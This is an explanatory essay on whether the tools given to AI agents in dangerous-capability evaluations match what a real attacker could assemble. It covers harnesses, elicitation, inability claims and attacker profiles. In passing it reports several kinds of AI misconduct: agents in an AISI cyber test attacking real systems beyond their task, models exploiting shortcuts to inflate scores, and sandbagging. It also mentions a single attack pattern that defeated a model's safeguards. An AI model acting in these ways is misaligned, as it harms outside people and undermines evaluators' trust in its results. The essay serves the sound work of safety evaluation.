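# Tool-set completeness in AI agent evaluations

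## How agents are tested and why their tools matter

An AI agent is an AI model run in a loop in which it chooses actions, uses tools and sees the results. The model is a large neural network that takes in text and produces text. It can explain how to rename a file, but software around it has to turn its text into an action before the file is renamed. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) says agents usually have four parts: a language model that reasons and plans, a part that takes in what the environment sends back, a part that acts, and a memory that carries information from one step to the next. The ability to act matters for safety because actions can be impossible to undo. A filter can hold back a harmful sentence, but nobody can recall an email after an agent has sent it.

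Developers, government institutes and independent firms test agents to learn whether they could help someone do serious harm, for instance by breaking into a computer network. The testers choose both the tasks and the tools. Tool-set completeness means, roughly, that those tools are as good as the ones a real attacker could give the same model. If they are worse, an agent's failure at a task is only weak evidence that the risk is low.

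### One task, three sets of tools

Suppose a town library has a small program that calculates late fees, and the librarian complains that it charges people who return a book on the day it is due. The agent's task is to find and fix the fault. Afterwards, a separate program, the grader, runs the repaired version on a list of returns that the agent never sees and checks the fees.

In the first run, the model has only the librarian's complaint. It answers that the program probably charges for returns "on or after" the due date when it should charge only for returns after it. This is decent advice, but the model scores zero because the grader has no repaired program to run.

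The second run adds a file reader as a tool. A tool is anything outside the model that the agent can call to act or to learn something. The harness, which many papers call a scaffold, is the software around the model that supplies prompts, tools, memory and retries. The model writes a request for the main file in a fixed format, and the harness fetches the file and adds its contents to the text that the model reads next. Now the model can find the line at fault. The program subtracts the due time from the return time and charges a fee if the result is zero or more. The agent submits a repair that charges a fee only if the result is more than zero, and the harness applies it. The grader then tests a book returned at three in the afternoon on the due date, and the program still charges a fee. It stores each due date as midnight at the start of the day, so it treats that book as fifteen hours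 late.

In the third run the agent has a command line, so it can run programs as well as read them. It starts with the same wrong repair. Then it tests an afternoon return, sees the fee, opens the file that sets the due dates, changes the comparison to use whole calendar days, and repeats the test. No fee appears, and the grader passes the repair.

The model was the same throughout. Only the tool set changed, and the score changed with it. A tool set is all the tools an agent has in one evaluation.

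In the third run, the command line operated inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent is tested, so a bad command could damage only a disposable copy. The agent also had a budget, which limited the tokens, attempts, time and money it could use on the task. Tokens are the word fragments a model reads and writes, and every file and line of program output it reads uses some of them. If the budget had run out after the first repair, the third run would have scored the same as the second.

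The library example exaggerates how much running code helps, because a quick reading misses its fault and a single trial exposes it. Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *To Run or Not to Run*, compared conditions close to the second and third runs on 200 real bugs from public software projects. In one condition, agents could search, read and edit files, but they were told not to run the project's tests, and the software those tests need was missing. In the other, they could run anything. On two sets of 100 bugs, Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code fixed 63% and 64% without running the code, and 64% and 67% with it. OpenAI's Codex fixed 74% and 73% without, and 73% and 75% with.

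Part of the reason is that many of the bugs were easy to see. These two agents finished after a single edit in 54–66% of cases. Another part is that the agents often ran the wrong check. Of the repairs that failed, 81–100% had passed the agent's own tests. This is like running the library program but testing it with a book returned at midnight.

With 100 bugs in each set, the experiment could miss a real difference of several points. Claude Code also broke the rule occasionally, and when the researchers blocked the test commands, it scored 63% on the second set, compared with 67% without the block. The experiment had no condition without files, so its results don't apply to the jump from the first run to the second.

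Comparisons of whole harnesses also give mixed results. A survey, *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), collects bug-fixing scores for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, that range from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the harness. For the later Claude Opus 4 and 4.5, the range is only 73.2% to 77.6%. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) reports a still smaller effect from a test of three newer models on 642 programming tasks. One harness offered only a command line, and two others added special tools for reading, searching and editing files. The choice of harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run succeeded, the choice of model 2.7%, and the task 32%. But an agent can already read, search and edit files from a command line, so the extra tools mostly duplicated functions it had, and the comparison cannot show what happens when a function is missing.

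*Same Model, Different Harness* (2026) concludes that evaluators should treat the model and the harness as a single solver. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) goes further and holds that a score reported without the amount of help the harness gave "is not interpretable". That looks overstated for everyday programming with a command line, but it is true for the library task, because a reader who saw only a score of zero could not tell whether the model was weak or had no way to open the file.

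### What the tests decide

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do, or help someone do, something seriously harmful. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) separates claims about capability from claims about whether a model's safeguards hold and claims about which of two models is better, because each needs its own setup. A tester can compare two models fairly by giving both the same plain harness. But to find out what one model can do, the tester should use the strongest credible setup, with the tools and budget that a capable user would reasonably have.

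Developers use the results to make decisions. *Evaluation Design*, a section of an AI safety textbook, describes thresholds, fixed in advance, at which a worrying result may pause training, force the developer to add controls, or stop a release. A reassuring result lets training or release go ahead and supports an "inability claim" that the model cannot give a specified attacker a specified dangerous capability. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024) lays out what a full argument of this kind would need for cyberattacks, including a written account, with transcripts, of how the testers tried to get the best out of the model, for independent reviewers to examine.

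In practice, evaluations are often less strict. The blog post *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* quotes one report that calls a group of hacking exercises "effective rule-out evaluations". The report's reasoning is that a model that cannot do the exercises is unlikely to help an expert or operate alone. This holds only if the model had a fair chance at them.

Governments also use these tests, but they mostly cannot block a release. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) receives models before release under voluntary agreements, and in October 2026 a minister confirmed that it was testing Google's Gemini 4 Argon, according to The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*. The institute wrote that month in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that it does not seek to mandate requirements for developers.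 In August the White House finished its own framework for testing models' hacking ability, but developers are free to decline, as Stanciuc (2026) notes in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers*. The American testing centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research, the Associated Press reported in *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). The decision to release therefore stays largely with the developer, and outsiders may have only the developer's summary of a failed test.

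### Why a failure proves less than a success

If an agent completes a dangerous task even once, and a check of the transcript finds no cheating, then the capability exists and anyone who can assemble the same setup can have it. A failure shows only that this model did not complete the task with these tools and this budget. To establish that the model cannot do it, the tester would have to rule out every setup an attacker might try, but the tester has tried only a handful.

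*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) gives an old but clear example. In the CyberSecEval 2 test, GPT-4 Turbo exploited 5% of a set of buffer overflows, a common kind of memory fault in software. The Naptime project then gave the same model a new harness, and the model exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when it had several attempts. The model itself had not changed, so the 5% score was far below the limit of what it could do.

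Elicitation is the work of getting a trained model to perform as well as it can. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* lists methods such as better prompts, outside tools, choosing the best of several answers, and having several copies of the model criticise one another. The institute cites research in which such methods improved performance as much as using five to twenty times the training compute would have. Under-elicitation means measuring less than the model can do because the test setup held it back. OpenAI calls this a measurement failure when the tester could have avoided it, and recommends that reports describe a score as a lower bound if it was still rising when the testers stopped.

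*What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluations cannot set an upper bound on capability at all, which comes close to saying that failed tests are worthless. But it also argues that, for misuse, testers need only worry about what people can actually get from the model, and people have limited skill, money and time. If an agent fails badly with everything such a person could plausibly supply, the failure is some evidence that people couldn't misuse the model for that task. If the agent had less than that, the relevant test has not yet been run.

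Checking for cheating matters because successes can mislead too. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured in human working time, that it can complete with a given reliability. OpenAI reports that METR, an independent evaluation organisation, first put GPT-5.4's time horizon at roughly 13 hours. The figure fell to about 6 hours after reviewers removed the runs in which the model had exploited a shortcut.

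### Four causes of a misleadingly low score

A missing tool can produce a low score that understates the model's ability. So can a budget that is too small, a refusal or a broken task. These problems need different remedies, so a tester who confuses them will fix the wrong thing.

In the second library run, the agent could not test its repair because it lacked the necessary tool. A longer budget would only have given it more time to read the file and perhaps guess a correct repair.

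An agent with the tools it needs can still run out of tokens before it finishes a task. OpenAI reports that when AISI raised the token budget in its simulated computer networks from 10 million to 100 million, performance improved by up to 59% and was still improving at the highest budget. Tools and budget also interact. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* tested two models on 50 tasks under three harnesses. For the same model, success rates differed by no more than 8 percentage points across harnesses, but one harness could use up to 40 times as many tokens per solved task as another. A budget that is ample with one harness may therefore be too small with another.

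Developers train models to refuse dangerous requests, so a tester who counts refusals as failures is measuring willingness rather than capability. An attacker may get around these refusals. AISI's specialists found a single attack pattern that defeated GPT-5.5's safeguards on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied. OpenAI (2026) says that some outside cyber evaluations therefore deliberately lower the safeguards to measure the underlying capability. METR (2026) received both the final version of GPT-5.6 Sol and a "railfree" version for its evaluation.

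Even a capable agent with good tools fails when the task is broken, for example because a file is missing or the grader rejects a correct answer. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* lost 13 runs because two of the harnesses gave the agent a different version of a supporting program than the grader used. The agent rebuilt a component with that version, and the grader crashed. The connection between the harness and the benchmark can also cause failures. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (2026) cites a comparison by Zheng and colleagues in which one harness scored 19.1% through a minimal connection and 73.4% through a full one.

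(A model might also underperform on purpose, which evaluators call sandbagging. That is a problem with the model's conduct rather than with the setup, and better tools would not cure it.)

Three of the four causes tend to leave evidence. A refusal appears in the transcript, a run that hits its budget stops partway through, and someone usually discovers a broken task by giving the grader a solution known to be correct. A missing tool is harder to spot because the transcript shows an agent that tried, guessed and got it wrong, as it would if the model were not good enough. Testers can tell the two apart by supplying the tool and running the task again, but only if they have thought of the tool.

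Sandboxing makes it harder to provide a complete tool set, since some tools are risky to supply. In August 2026 AISI disclosed that agents in one of its cyber evaluations had taken action against real people beyond their task. AISI explains in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it had given the agents internet access to mirror what an attacker would have. In a small number of runs, the agents used that access against real systems. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened the access before it resumed most of its testing. Each such restriction makes the test safer to run but may also remove something an attacker still has.

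## What makes a tool set complete

Whether a tool set is complete depends on who the attacker is, which tasks the test covers, how much the attacker can spend on them, and when the attack would happen. For example, if an evaluator cuts off an agent's internet access to make a test safer, this may make no difference or may ruin the test, depending on these four factors.

The attacker profile is a written statement of the skill, money, time, infrastructure and access that the evaluator assumes the attacker has. It determines the reachable tools, meaning those the attacker could obtain or build in the time allowed. The tasks also matter, because tools that suit one job may be useless for another. The agent needed only a command line to fix the library's late-fee program, but that might not have been enough to read due dates from photographs of stamped cards.

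The budget matters because some tools use more of it than others to do the same work. In *SWE-Bench Pro V2*, the model Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task with one harness and 2.6 million with another. The date also matters because people keep releasing new tools, so a set that was complete in March may be incomplete by June.

At least one AI developer has adopted a rule close to this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a framework under which testers may connect the model to "whichever tools and plugins will maximize its performance", with effort scaled to the resources of the relevant attackers. The review marks the framework down for not specifying those resources. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) recommends that evaluators record which attacker their effort corresponds to before they test, so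 that they cannot change the attacker afterwards to fit the result.

### Same products, same functions, same success rate

An evaluator who says an agent had "the attacker's tools" could mean that it had the same products, that it had the same functions, or that it could succeed as often as the attacker.

A tool set is easiest to check by product, because the evaluator only has to compare two lists. But the agent rarely needs the exact product. A function is what a tool does for the agent, and different products can serve the same function. For example, giving an attacker a second text editor adds little to what the attacker can do.

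Jo and Wilson (2025), in *Position*, borrow two rules from educational testing. Under an AND rule, a question requires every skill involved, as 3 + 4 − 1 requires both addition and subtraction. Under an OR rule, any one of several skills is enough. Tools usually combine the two rules, because a task needs all of its functions but any of several products can provide each function. Removing a product has little effect if another one covers its function, but removing the last one can make the whole task impossible.

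Even with the same functions, two agents can succeed at different rates. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) studied agents that reproduce the results of scientific papers by running the papers' code. Claude Opus 4.6 read its answer off a picture of a graph in 31% of runs with one harness, but in only 3% with another. The value of reading graphs depended heavily on when the agent did it. After the code had run cleanly, 93% of the answers read from graphs were correct, but only about half were correct when the agent fell back on graphs after abandoning the code.

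Rodionov (2026), in *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents*, tested a general-purpose agent on ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games whose rules the player has to work out. It did worse than an agent built for those games. Rodionov had told the general-purpose agent a convention for when to restart, but it used the convention badly. Its results improved when he had a simple script make that decision by following the same convention.

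An inability claim is about whether an attacker would succeed, so completeness has to be defined by success rates. Lists of functions are still the practical way to look for gaps, because nobody can work out a success rate without running the agent.

### The tool shortfall

Let R be the reachable tools and E the evaluation's tool set. Let p(S) be the agent's success rate with a selection S of tools, on the stated tasks and at the stated budget. Then:

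tool shortfall = (the highest p(S) for any selection S from R) − p(E)

The evaluation's tool set is complete if the shortfall is below a tolerance the evaluator stated in advance. For every selection S, p(S) is the rate the agent reaches after someone has made a competent effort to set it up, so that the effect of a poor prompt isn't mistaken for a fault in a tool.

Suppose an agent has to turn a box of scanned parish registers into a searchable table. It must sort the scans, read the handwriting, convert the old dates, match variant spellings of names, and build the table. If each step independently works 80% of the time, the agent completes the whole task in 0.8⁵ = 33% of runs. Without a tool that reads handwriting, the agent has to guess from clues such as file names, and that step works only 10% of the time. Overall success falls to 0.8⁴ × 0.1 = 4%. If an attacker could get a handwriting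 tool, the evaluation would understate the agent's success rate by 29 percentage points. Average success per step falls only from 80% to 66%, so a report that gave only that average would hide most of the drop in overall success.

The damage is also easy to miss when two functions are absent. Suppose the agent also lacks a date converter, and the success rate of that step drops to 10% too. The agent then completes the task in 0.5% of runs. Adding either tool alone raises this to 4%, which a tester with a few dozen runs could mistake for noise, while adding both raises it to 33%. The formula therefore compares selections of tools rather than single tools.

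Giving the agent every reachable tool at once might seem simpler, but it can leave part of the shortfall in place. Suppose the agent scores 10% with the evaluation's set, 30% with a small selection of tools, and 22% with every reachable tool. The shortfall is 30 − 10 = 20 points. Supplying every reachable tool raises the score to 22%, which is still 8 points below the score with the small selection.

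Extra tools can hurt performance because their descriptions and output add to the text the model has to read, and because they give it more ways to choose badly. *LOCA-bench* (2026), which tests agents as that text grows very long, found that Claude Opus 4.5 did worse inside Anthropic's own feature-rich agent framework than without it. In the logs, the model launched many subagents (helper agents that each take part of the job) to collect information about quizzes and assignments, but did not give them the tools to fetch it. The model then had to do the work itself with much of its space for text already used up, which may explain the worse result. An attacker who noticed this would turn the subagents off, so an evaluator should try that too.

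Evaluators cannot calculate the maximum exactly, because even twenty tools allow more than a million selections. In practice, they test a few promising selections and use the best score to set a lower bound on the shortfall. But the best score may be high by chance. If twenty selections all have a true success rate of 10% and testers run each one 50 times, the highest score will average about 18%. Running the top selection again on fresh attempts exposes a false shortfall of this kind.

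The right tolerance depends on the decision and on how often an attacker can try. A four-point gap matters far more between 1% and 5% than between 60% and 64%. In fifty independent attempts, an attacker with a 1% chance of success each time has about a 40% chance of succeeding at least once, while an attacker with a 5% chance each time has about a 92% chance. OpenAI similarly warns that a low success rate can still matter if an attacker has the resources to try repeatedly.

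Some targets limit repeated attempts, so p(S) should be the chance of success within the whole budget, with as many attempts as the real target would permit. Wei, Stroebl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents*, distinguish environments that an attacker can reset from those that keep the effects of earlier attempts, such as a login page that locks the account after several failures.

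### Hard cases

The definition of a tool is broad enough to take in some odd things.

A second AI model counts as a reachable tool if the attacker could rent it, and its fees come out of the budget. Wei and colleagues excluded stronger models and other outside help when they studied how far an attacker could improve an agent with a small amount of computing, because they wanted to be sure that any danger came from the model they were testing. That makes sense for their purpose, but a real attacker has no reason to avoid outside help, so the completeness test should include the second model. A separate run without the tested model can show which of the two was responsible for the result.

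Human help is harder to classify. If the agent can send a question to a freelancer and get an answer, the freelancer counts as a tool and the wages come out of the budget. But a person who plans the attack and turns to the agent for help is not the agent's tool. *Safety case template for frontier AI* distinguishes automated tests, in which the agent works alone or with occasional hints, from human uplift experiments, in which people attempt the tasks with the model's help. To assess the risk from an attacker who works alongside the model, evaluators need an uplift experiment, and improving the agent's own tools can't replace it.

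The program a model runs in, called a harness, can affect its score more than its reasoning setting does. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that in September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 games in a standard harness and 99.9% in one adapted to OpenAI's system. With reasoning switched off, it still scored 96.7% in the adapted harness, 34 points more than in the standard harness with reasoning at the maximum. The model was still choosing the moves, so these results don't show that the harness could have played the games alone.

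A program counts toward completeness if the attacker could get it, however the work is divided between the model and the program. This excludes programs that only the evaluator could have written, such as one built around the test answers.

Evaluators sometimes give an agent other help that an attacker would lack, such as a hint or the correct result of an earlier step. This can help them find where the agent fails. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a study of models that handle images as well as text, measures performance on each task without help, with correct answers to the earlier steps, and with false answers to those steps. In the parish example, supplying correct transcriptions would raise overall success from 33% to 41%, because the agent would have only four steps left to get right.

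If the attacker could not get those transcriptions, they are not reachable tools and do not count towards the maximum. The evaluation's own set may still include them, and then the shortfall can be negative, meaning that the test was easier than the attack would be. A failure on such a test is more reassuring than usual, and a success is less alarming. But help makes up for a missing tool only if it applies to the step that needs the tool. If the agent cannot read handwriting, it will complete at most 10% of runs even if the evaluator does the other four steps by hand.

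### From a failed test to an inability claim

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a given use. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) predicted that early safety cases would rest on models' inability to do dangerous things, and that later ones would need other grounds because models would eventually cross the dangerous capability thresholds. As long as developers argue from inability, they need four premises to conclude that a model that fails a test lacks the capability.

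1. The tools cover the attacker's, so the tool shortfall is below the tolerance.
2. The elicitation was competent, so the attacker would not get more out of the same model and tools.
3. The tasks represent the threat, so an agent that fails them would also fail at the real thing.
4. Nothing relevant changes later, so neither the model nor the reachable tools improve enough to matter while the claim is in force.

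Published versions of the argument divide it into slightly different premises. *Safety Cases* (2024) includes a premise that the evaluators' red team, who play the attacker, can compete with real users at finding harmful strategies. *Declare and Justify* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) lists complete threat modelling, valid test tasks and adequate elicitation. Neither has a separate premise about tools, and *Safety case template for frontier AI* counts tools among the methods of elicitation.

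Tools are better kept separate, because a tester can write excellent prompts and still leave out a necessary tool. The template also allows less elicitation effort for less sophisticated attackers. That is reasonable for prompts and training, which take skill, but risky for tools, because an unskilled attacker can download software that a skilled programmer wrote.

Competent elicitation partly means making sure that the parts of the setup don't conflict. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) describes an evaluation in which the benchmark's instructions called for the agent to abstain while the harness encouraged it to return as much as possible. An agent can fail under such conflicting demands even if it has every ability and tool it needs. The template suggests that, at the highest standard, testers keep revising the prompts, training and harness on practice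 tasks until avoidable failures disappear and further work brings little improvement. But more preparation does not always help. Rodionov found that, in a maze game, extra tutorial experience could make his agent worse.

The premise about tasks is necessary because evaluators rarely test the real attack. They use proxy tasks that are safer and easier to grade, and that they believe are good indicators of the real ability. As Barnett and Thiergart point out, failure on a proxy task is reassuring only if anyone who could carry out the dangerous task could also do the proxy.

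Tools often let an agent complete a task without an ability the task would otherwise require. A person who fails a test of mental arithmetic can still keep a shop's accounts with a calculator. Evaluators commonly split a dangerous capability into component abilities, test those, and combine the results into an overall probability. *Towards evaluations-based safety cases for AI scheming* (2024) sets out this procedure. If an attacker's tool makes one of the components unnecessary, the overall probability will be too low, so an evaluator has to choose the proxy tasks with the attacker's tools in mind.

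*Safety Cases* requires the system to stay incapable even as it learns or as its developers modify it during use. Better tools can also invalidate an inability claim, even if the model itself doesn't change. The template calls for watching for new kinds of attack, revising the safety case when they appear, and having a procedure for taking the model offline quickly. That last step is impossible for a model whose weights, the numbers it learned in training, are public, because people will already have copies. An inability claim about an open model therefore has to allow for tools that don't exist yet.

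The argument requires all four premises to be true. If an evaluator is 90% confident in each, and the premises are independent, the argument supports 66% confidence (0.9⁴) that the model is incapable. This is a minimum, because the model might be incapable even if a premise is false. The template treats its claims as true or false, and suggests adding probabilities in later research.

Barnett and Thiergart want regulators to make developers publish such assumptions, justify them to outside experts, and halt development if the justification is inadequate. Publishing the assumptions would take fairly little work and would be useful even to someone who opposes the halt. At present, someone reading the report of a failed test often cannot tell whether anyone has considered the attacker's tools.

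### Can evaluators outperform attackers?

In December 2024 the same two researchers raised a more general objection. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that a failed test shows a low risk of misuse only if the evaluators are better than the attackers at finding dangerous capabilities. An attacker needs only one route to misuse, so the evaluators have to find every route that any attacker could find. The researchers accept that evaluators could meet this condition in principle, but consider it extremely likely that existing evaluations overlook important threats or fail to bring out the model's full capabilities.

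The main reply, also from the paper, is that evaluators may have advantages that attackers lack. They may get a version of the model without safety training, as METR did with GPT-5.6 Sol, or permission to train it further for the dangerous task, while the public has only monitored access. These advantages depend on developers keeping the weights secure, because attackers with stolen or published weights have much the same access as evaluators. According to the paper, evaluators can probably outdo amateurs but may not match a state.

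Against an attacker who rents ordinary cloud computing and uses public software, the reply works fairly well for model access but less well for tools. A model with no safety training still cannot read handwriting if it lacks both the ability and a tool for it. Further training might teach it to read handwriting unaided, but the evaluator would have to show that this had happened. Privileged access to the model therefore does not excuse a poor tool set.

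Evaluators only need a tool set that comes within the tolerance of the best one attackers assemble. An attacker who relies on public software has few tools that an evaluator could not also get. But many attackers will try many selections of tools, and the evaluators' set has to be measured against the best of those selections.

The paper also suggests that future models might depend less on scaffolding and specialised tools, though it calls this very uncertain. The bug-fixing scores in *From Question Answering to Task Completion* fit this idea, since the choice of harness affected them less for newer models. But the survey covers fewer harnesses for those models, and the trend may not hold for tasks that need special equipment or data.

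### What the model itself contributes

If the tools in a complete set are powerful enough, a success may reflect the tools more than the model. A developer could then reasonably object that its model is being blamed for what free software can do. Wei and colleagues excluded outside help from their experiments for this reason. *Life After Benchmark Saturation* concludes that the effects of model and harness are "not cleanly separable", because the harness limits the ways an agent can reach a solution and the model determines how well the agent uses them.

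To measure how much the model contributes, an evaluator can run the same tasks with the same tools and no model. *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) recommends that any such comparison state which support changes, which outcome it affects and what resources it uses. Here, the model changes. Something still has to operate the tools, so the evaluator needs either a fixed script or people with the attacker's level of skill. If the agent succeeds in 33% of attempts, the model adds 30 percentage points when those people succeed in 3% and 2 points when they succeed in 31%.

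Researchers who estimate risk use the same idea. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) assesses an openly released model by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) estimates how much harm each type of attacker would do without AI, then how much more they would do with it.

*Battery-Sim-Agent* (2026) describes an agent that adjusts the settings of a battery simulator until its output matches measurements from a battery. The agent receives detailed feedback after each round. To test whether the feedback alone explained the agent's success, the researchers gave richer feedback to ordinary optimisation programs with no language model. On one test case, an optimiser's error rose from 1.0% with simple feedback to 3.7% with richer feedback, and another optimiser failed completely,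 so the feedback was not enough by itself. However, the optimiser with 1.0% error did very well on that case without a language model, so an evaluator should run the comparison on all the tasks before crediting the model with anything.

The same study shows that such a comparison cannot divide the credit for a result between the model and the harness. With the full harness, a large version of the Qwen2.5 model had an average error of 3.3%. Replacing it with a much smaller version raised the error to 30%, and keeping the large version but removing its memory of earlier rounds raised it to 33%. Each part looks responsible for nearly the whole result because neither works well without the other. A developer can still decide on a release without dividing the credit, because it needs to know how much more an attacker could do with the model than without it, which the comparison with no model measures.

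The result depends on what the attacker is assumed to have without the new model. If that includes other AI models, the attacker could use one of those instead, and the new model's contribution will look smaller. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) accepts comparison with existing models as useful but warns against relying on it alone. If each new model raises an attacker's success rate by 5 points over the previous one, and developers worry only about increases of 10 points or more, the rate will rise by 30 points over six releases without any single release causing concern. A second comparison, with the same tools but no AI model, would show the whole rise.

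## How to specify the attacker's resources

The tools an attacker could use depend on who the attacker is. In the example of the scanned parish registers, a hobbyist with a laptop and a free weekend may find no program that can read an eighteenth-century clerk's handwriting. A small firm with a month and a few thousand dollars could rent graphics processors, the chips that run most large AI models, and adapt a public handwriting model to that clerk's writing. An agent without a handwriting reader succeeds in 4% of runs. That figure is right for an attacker like the hobbyist but 29 percentage points too low for one like the firm.

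### Six attributes

Developers often describe attackers too loosely to settle such questions. James Zhang collected the descriptions in twelve developers' safety policies for *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, a master's project at Tsinghua University. The coding-AI company Magic gave an unusually exact description of its attacker, a talented computer science undergraduate with three months and $1 million of computing. Microsoft's policy mentions a "low-skilled actor" in its section on cyberattacks but gives no budget or deadline. Zhang found no description of an attacker in the policies of Cohere, NAVER or Nvidia.

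Without a description of the attacker's resources, a tester has no basis for even simple choices, such as whether an agent should get five attempts at a task or a hundred. Wei and colleagues compared published cyber tests and found that agents got 3 attempts in one benchmark, 12 in OpenAI's report on o3 and o4-mini, and 30 in Anthropic's report on Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

Zhang proposes to describe every attacker by six attributes. Each has four or five tiers, and there are 29 tiers in all.

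| Attribute | What it covers | Lowest tier | Highest tier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Skill with AI models | Types prompts into an existing service | Does things the field thought impossible |
| Domain knowledge | Expertise in the field of the attack, without AI | None | Intuitive mastery |
| Organisational capacity | How many people, and how they work together | One to four people who do everything | An institution of 100 or more |
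| Operational infrastructure | Equipment and facilities already at hand | Public resources | Large permanent facilities |
| Financial capacity | Money to acquire more | Under $1,000 | Over $10 million |
| Time horizon | Preparation and attack together | Under a day | Over six months |

The attacker's skill with AI limits what they can build around a model. The middle tiers range from hosting a model, to connecting it to other software, to changing its weights. Domain knowledge affects which tools the attacker would think of and which steps the agent can skip. Zhang suggests giving the agent hints on the steps the attacker already understands, so that it doesn't fail at something the attacker would never have asked it to do. A larger organisation can divide the work and keep it going, so a test with one short session may underrate what the organisation could do.

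Infrastructure, money and time largely determine which tools an attacker can reach. Infrastructure is what the attacker already has, money determines what else they can buy or rent, and time limits how much of that can be ready before the attack. An attacker who owns only a laptop but has $20,000 and a month can reach many more tools than the laptop alone provides.

The evidence behind the tiers is thin. For money, Zhang relied mainly on a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe between 1994 and 2013, nearly all of which cost less than $50,000. For time, he combined records of how long terrorists had planned their attacks with records of how long intruders had been inside computer networks before anyone noticed. He acknowledges that these measure different phases of an attack. Neither shows how long an attacker with a capable AI agent would need, so the tiers are more useful as a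 shared vocabulary than as a guide to which attackers are likely.

The tiers are also hard to apply consistently. Zhang's definitions put computing that anyone can rent in the lowest infrastructure tier, but he places a criminal group with rented infrastructure in the third tier, which he defines as purpose-built infrastructure that the attacker owns and runs. In his other example, he places a lone researcher with little experience of AI beyond consumer services in the tier for people who host their own models. An evaluator using the taxonomy should therefore write down the actual resources, such as "$18,000 and thirty days", next to the tier.

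Zhang's advice to fix the profile before testing comes from medicine and economics, where researchers often publish an analysis plan before they see the results. Without a fixed profile, an evaluator whose agent fails with 10 million tokens and succeeds with 100 million could decide afterwards that the attacker would have had only 10 million. Zhang wants developers to put complete profiles in their safety policies and to state, for each new model, how the tests matched them. An outside body would check both and keep a public register. If an evaluator is unsure about the attacker's resources, Zhang allows a range, such as any time up to a month. The test should then use the top of the range, since an attacker with a month can do whatever an attacker with a week can.

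### An attacker who rents

A useful reference attacker is a motivated person, or a group of up to five, with, say, $18,000 and thirty days. "Motivated" means that they will spend all their money and time if it helps. They rent ordinary cloud computing and use publicly available software. They program well enough to build software around a model and to retrain an open one, and they know the basic ideas of the field they are attacking but are not experts in it.

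This attacker can rent CPUs and GPUs, pay for commercial AI services, and use any software that is free or on sale to the public, from web browsers to specialist analysis programs. They have no custom hardware, insider access or state support. For comparison, RAND, an American research organisation, sorts attackers who might steal a model's weights into five levels. In Zhang's summary, an attacker at the second-lowest level is one person proficient in information security who has a few weeks, up to $10,000 and personal equipment.

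Each exclusion removes certain tools. Without custom hardware, the attacker cannot use a device that someone would have to design and manufacture for the attack. Without insider access, they have no private source code, internal documents or staff accounts. Without state support, they lack the unpublished tools and full-time specialists that a government programme might provide. An inability claim based on this attacker therefore does not cover a disgruntled employee or an intelligence agency.

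Renting matters most because it replaces a large purchase with a small hourly fee. Zhang puts the price of one H100, an Nvidia graphics processor widely used for AI, at roughly $40,000, which is more than twice the reference attacker's whole budget. Wei and colleagues estimated that eight hours on an H100 cost less than $36 at Amazon's published cloud prices in 2025, or about $4.50 an hour. If the attacker spends half the budget on these processors:

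$9,000 ÷ $4.50 per hour = 2,000 processor-hours

That is enough to run nearly three H100s continuously for thirty days, or 83 for one day. Cloud prices change, so an evaluator should recalculate using the price on the day of the test. At $3 an hour, for example, the same money would buy 3,000 hours.

The other half of the budget can go on AI services. In April 2026, according to Zhang, the open-weight model Kimi K2.5 cost $3 per million output tokens on its developer's service. If every token cost that much, $9,000 would buy 3 billion tokens, enough for thirty runs of 100 million tokens each, the largest token budget AISI used in its simulated networks.

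Renting also lets the attacker make many attempts at once. Renting eighty machines for one hour costs about the same as renting one machine for eighty hours, so an attacker in a hurry can start eighty attempts together and keep whichever succeeds. But no single attempt gets faster, and a job in which each step depends on the one before may gain little from extra machines.

An attacker who rents graphics processors can also run an open-weight model privately and train it further. Renting does not provide a closed model's weights, so the attacker can use a closed model only in the ways its provider offers. The profile must therefore state which kind of access the attacker has to the model under test.

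Computing power cannot replace some other resources, such as unpublished records or a laboratory instrument. It also does not lift a target's limit on repeated attempts, and the cloud company that owns the machines can still close the attacker's account.

An evaluator can usually rent everything this attacker can. If the evaluation's budget is much smaller than $18,000 per serious attempt, the evaluator should explain why in the report.

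### What $36 of computing bought

Wei and colleagues tested how much an attacker could improve an agent with 8 H100-hours, which is 1/250 of the processor time in the example above. They started with Qwen2.5-32B-Coder, an open-weight model from 2024, and an existing public harness. The main test was 36 puzzles from a hacking competition for high-school students. Each puzzle hides a piece of text, so the agent can check at once whether it has succeeded.

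The researchers allowed five classes of improvement:

- making more attempts
- allowing more steps within each attempt
- revising the prompt after a failure
- training the model on its own successful runs
- revising the agent's workflow

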